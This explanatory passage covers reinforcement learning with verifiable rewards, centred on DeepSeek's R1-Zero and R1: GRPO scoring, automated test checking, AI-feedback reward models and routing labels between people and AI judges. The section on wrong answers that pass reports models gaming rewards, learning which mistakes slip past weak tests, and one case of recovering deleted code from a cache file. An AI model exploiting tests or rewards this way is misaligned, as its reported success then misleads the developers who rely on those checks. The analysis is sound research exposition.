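For each question, the policy wrote 16 responses, and GRPO compared each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group has four responses, all in the right format, with accuracy rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct responses get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

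If only one of the four is correct, it gets about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, so DeepSeek needed problems that the model could solve sometimes but not always.

In training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, though current models are far better. The model's responses also became much longer, and it more often went back to check or correct its work, although nobody had shown it how. This was strong evidence that a model could learn such habits without human examples or comparisons.

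### Why no rater has to wait or be waited for

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in total. At ten minutes per response, a mathematician working full-time would need about 440 years to check them all. The whole run took about 198 hours, or 69 seconds per step. The system generated responses in sets of 8,192 and divided each set among 16 steps. On average, it generated, checked and trained on a set in about 18 minutes, which is less time than OpenAI waited for a single human label in 2019.

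Unlike a reward model, an answer key also doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. This may be why DeepSeek could use a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and replace the starting model in the penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Programs can still cause delays. Running the tests for a large piece of software takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on one software engineering benchmark, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. This gain was much smaller than those in mathematics.

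The experts do their work before training. People wrote the exam and competition problems, and most of the mathematics problems are useful only because someone worked out the answers. DeepSeek excluded proofs because they are hard to check. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but someone must still make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

Programming problems need tests, and competition websites don't publish theirs. DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated test inputs for 7,655 competition problems. DeepSeek then checked the tests against competitors' past submissions, discarding any test that known correct submissions failed and keeping tests that caught known incorrect ones.

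People also helped make R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, easier to read. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more conversational style. A model then produced thousands more examples in that style, and people checked the results.

These problems contain no private conversations, so verifiable rewards largely avoid the confidentiality constraint. A company could use its own unreleased code and tests without showing them to a rater, though a model trained on them might memorise parts. For general requests, DeepSeek used public prompts and prompts from users who had agreed to share them.

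### When a wrong answer passes

A program gives the same response the same score every time, so the agreement rate is perfect. But a weak test is also wrong every time. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. The harm depends on how often the policy succeeds:

| Programs that are correct | Rewarded programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
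| 1% | 83% |

Tests that work well on easy problems can therefore mostly reward mistakes on hard ones. Training makes this worse if the policy learns which mistakes pass, as Wen and colleagues' model did when they rewarded it for passing two easy tests. DeepSeek chose tests that caught the mistakes in past submissions, but a policy trained on millions of attempts may find mistakes that no competitor made. Guo and colleagues don't report how often wrong programs passed.

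Lucky guesses do less damage than gaps in a test. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions had between four and eight options, so a random guess would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time and earn the full reward, whatever the reasoning. But a random guess is no more likely to be right after one kind of reasoning than another, so a policy can't learn to exploit luck.

Better tests can't rule out every shortcut, because a policy may also find the answer somewhere it shouldn't look. Cursor's model, for example, recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file.

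### Tasks without an answer key

DeepSeek-R1's final stage of training supplemented the answer key with AI feedback for open-ended requests, such as writing a poem. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, in random order. The researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner and matched the preferred and rejected responses in overall length. They trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 of these pairs and another for safety on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

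The table compares R1-Zero with R1 before and after this final stage. GPT-4 Turbo judged the last two tests, which consist of open-ended requests.

| | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was already nearly as good as the finished model at mathematics, but much worse at open-ended requests. The final stage raised scores on two open-ended tests by 17 and 26 points. Some of the gain on one of them, Arena-Hard, may be superficial, because DeepSeek had used that test's judging instructions to produce its training labels. But people also liked R1, which shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

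DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer training, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek could therefore train for thousands of steps against an answer key but only hundreds against a reward model. Guo and colleagues call reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge.

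### Which comparisons still need a person

A developer can reserve human labels for the cases where they are most useful. Simply combining human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for the Reddit summaries. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

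In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead built a router that sends each comparison to either a person or a language model, and they report that this produced better labels. An invented example shows how this could happen. A developer has 8,000 easy comparisons and 2,000 hard ones. People are right 84% of the time on both. The language model is right on 90% of the easy ones, because it doesn't get tired or careless, but on only 55% of the hard ones. The costs use Lee and colleagues' prices.

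| Who labels the comparisons | Correct labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People label all of them | 84.0% | $6,700 |
| AI labels all of them | 83.0% | $600 |
| AI labels the easy ones, people the hard ones | 88.8% | $1,820 |

The saving depends on recognising the hard comparisons in advance. If the router assigned comparisons at random, it would be no more accurate than an ordinary mixture. Routing also leaves people with only the hard cases, so each human label may take longer and need a more expensive expert than these prices allow for.

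Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, apply the same idea during training. A fast reward model evaluates most responses, and a slower AI judge that can reason evaluates those for which the reward model's uncertainty is high. This avoids waiting for people, but it works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable. If the reward model had learned a shortcut and gave it high confidence, the affected responses wouldn't be sent to the judge.

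Developers can also use a small number of human labels to correct many AI ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes new work that does this and proves that the method can recover people's preferences under certain conditions. For example, if an AI judge picks the longer response 65% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time on the same pairs, the developer can estimate the judge's bias towards longer responses and adjust for it. But people have to label the kinds of response that the policy currently writes, so this correction goes out of date too as the policy changes.

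All these methods are easiest to justify when one response is really better. A 2025 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, presented routing alongside evidence that raters often disagree because they hold different views, not because one has made a mistake. If half of users want blunt advice and half want gentle advice, a router can't find the rater with the right answer. The developer has to decide whose preference to follow, or train the model to ask.
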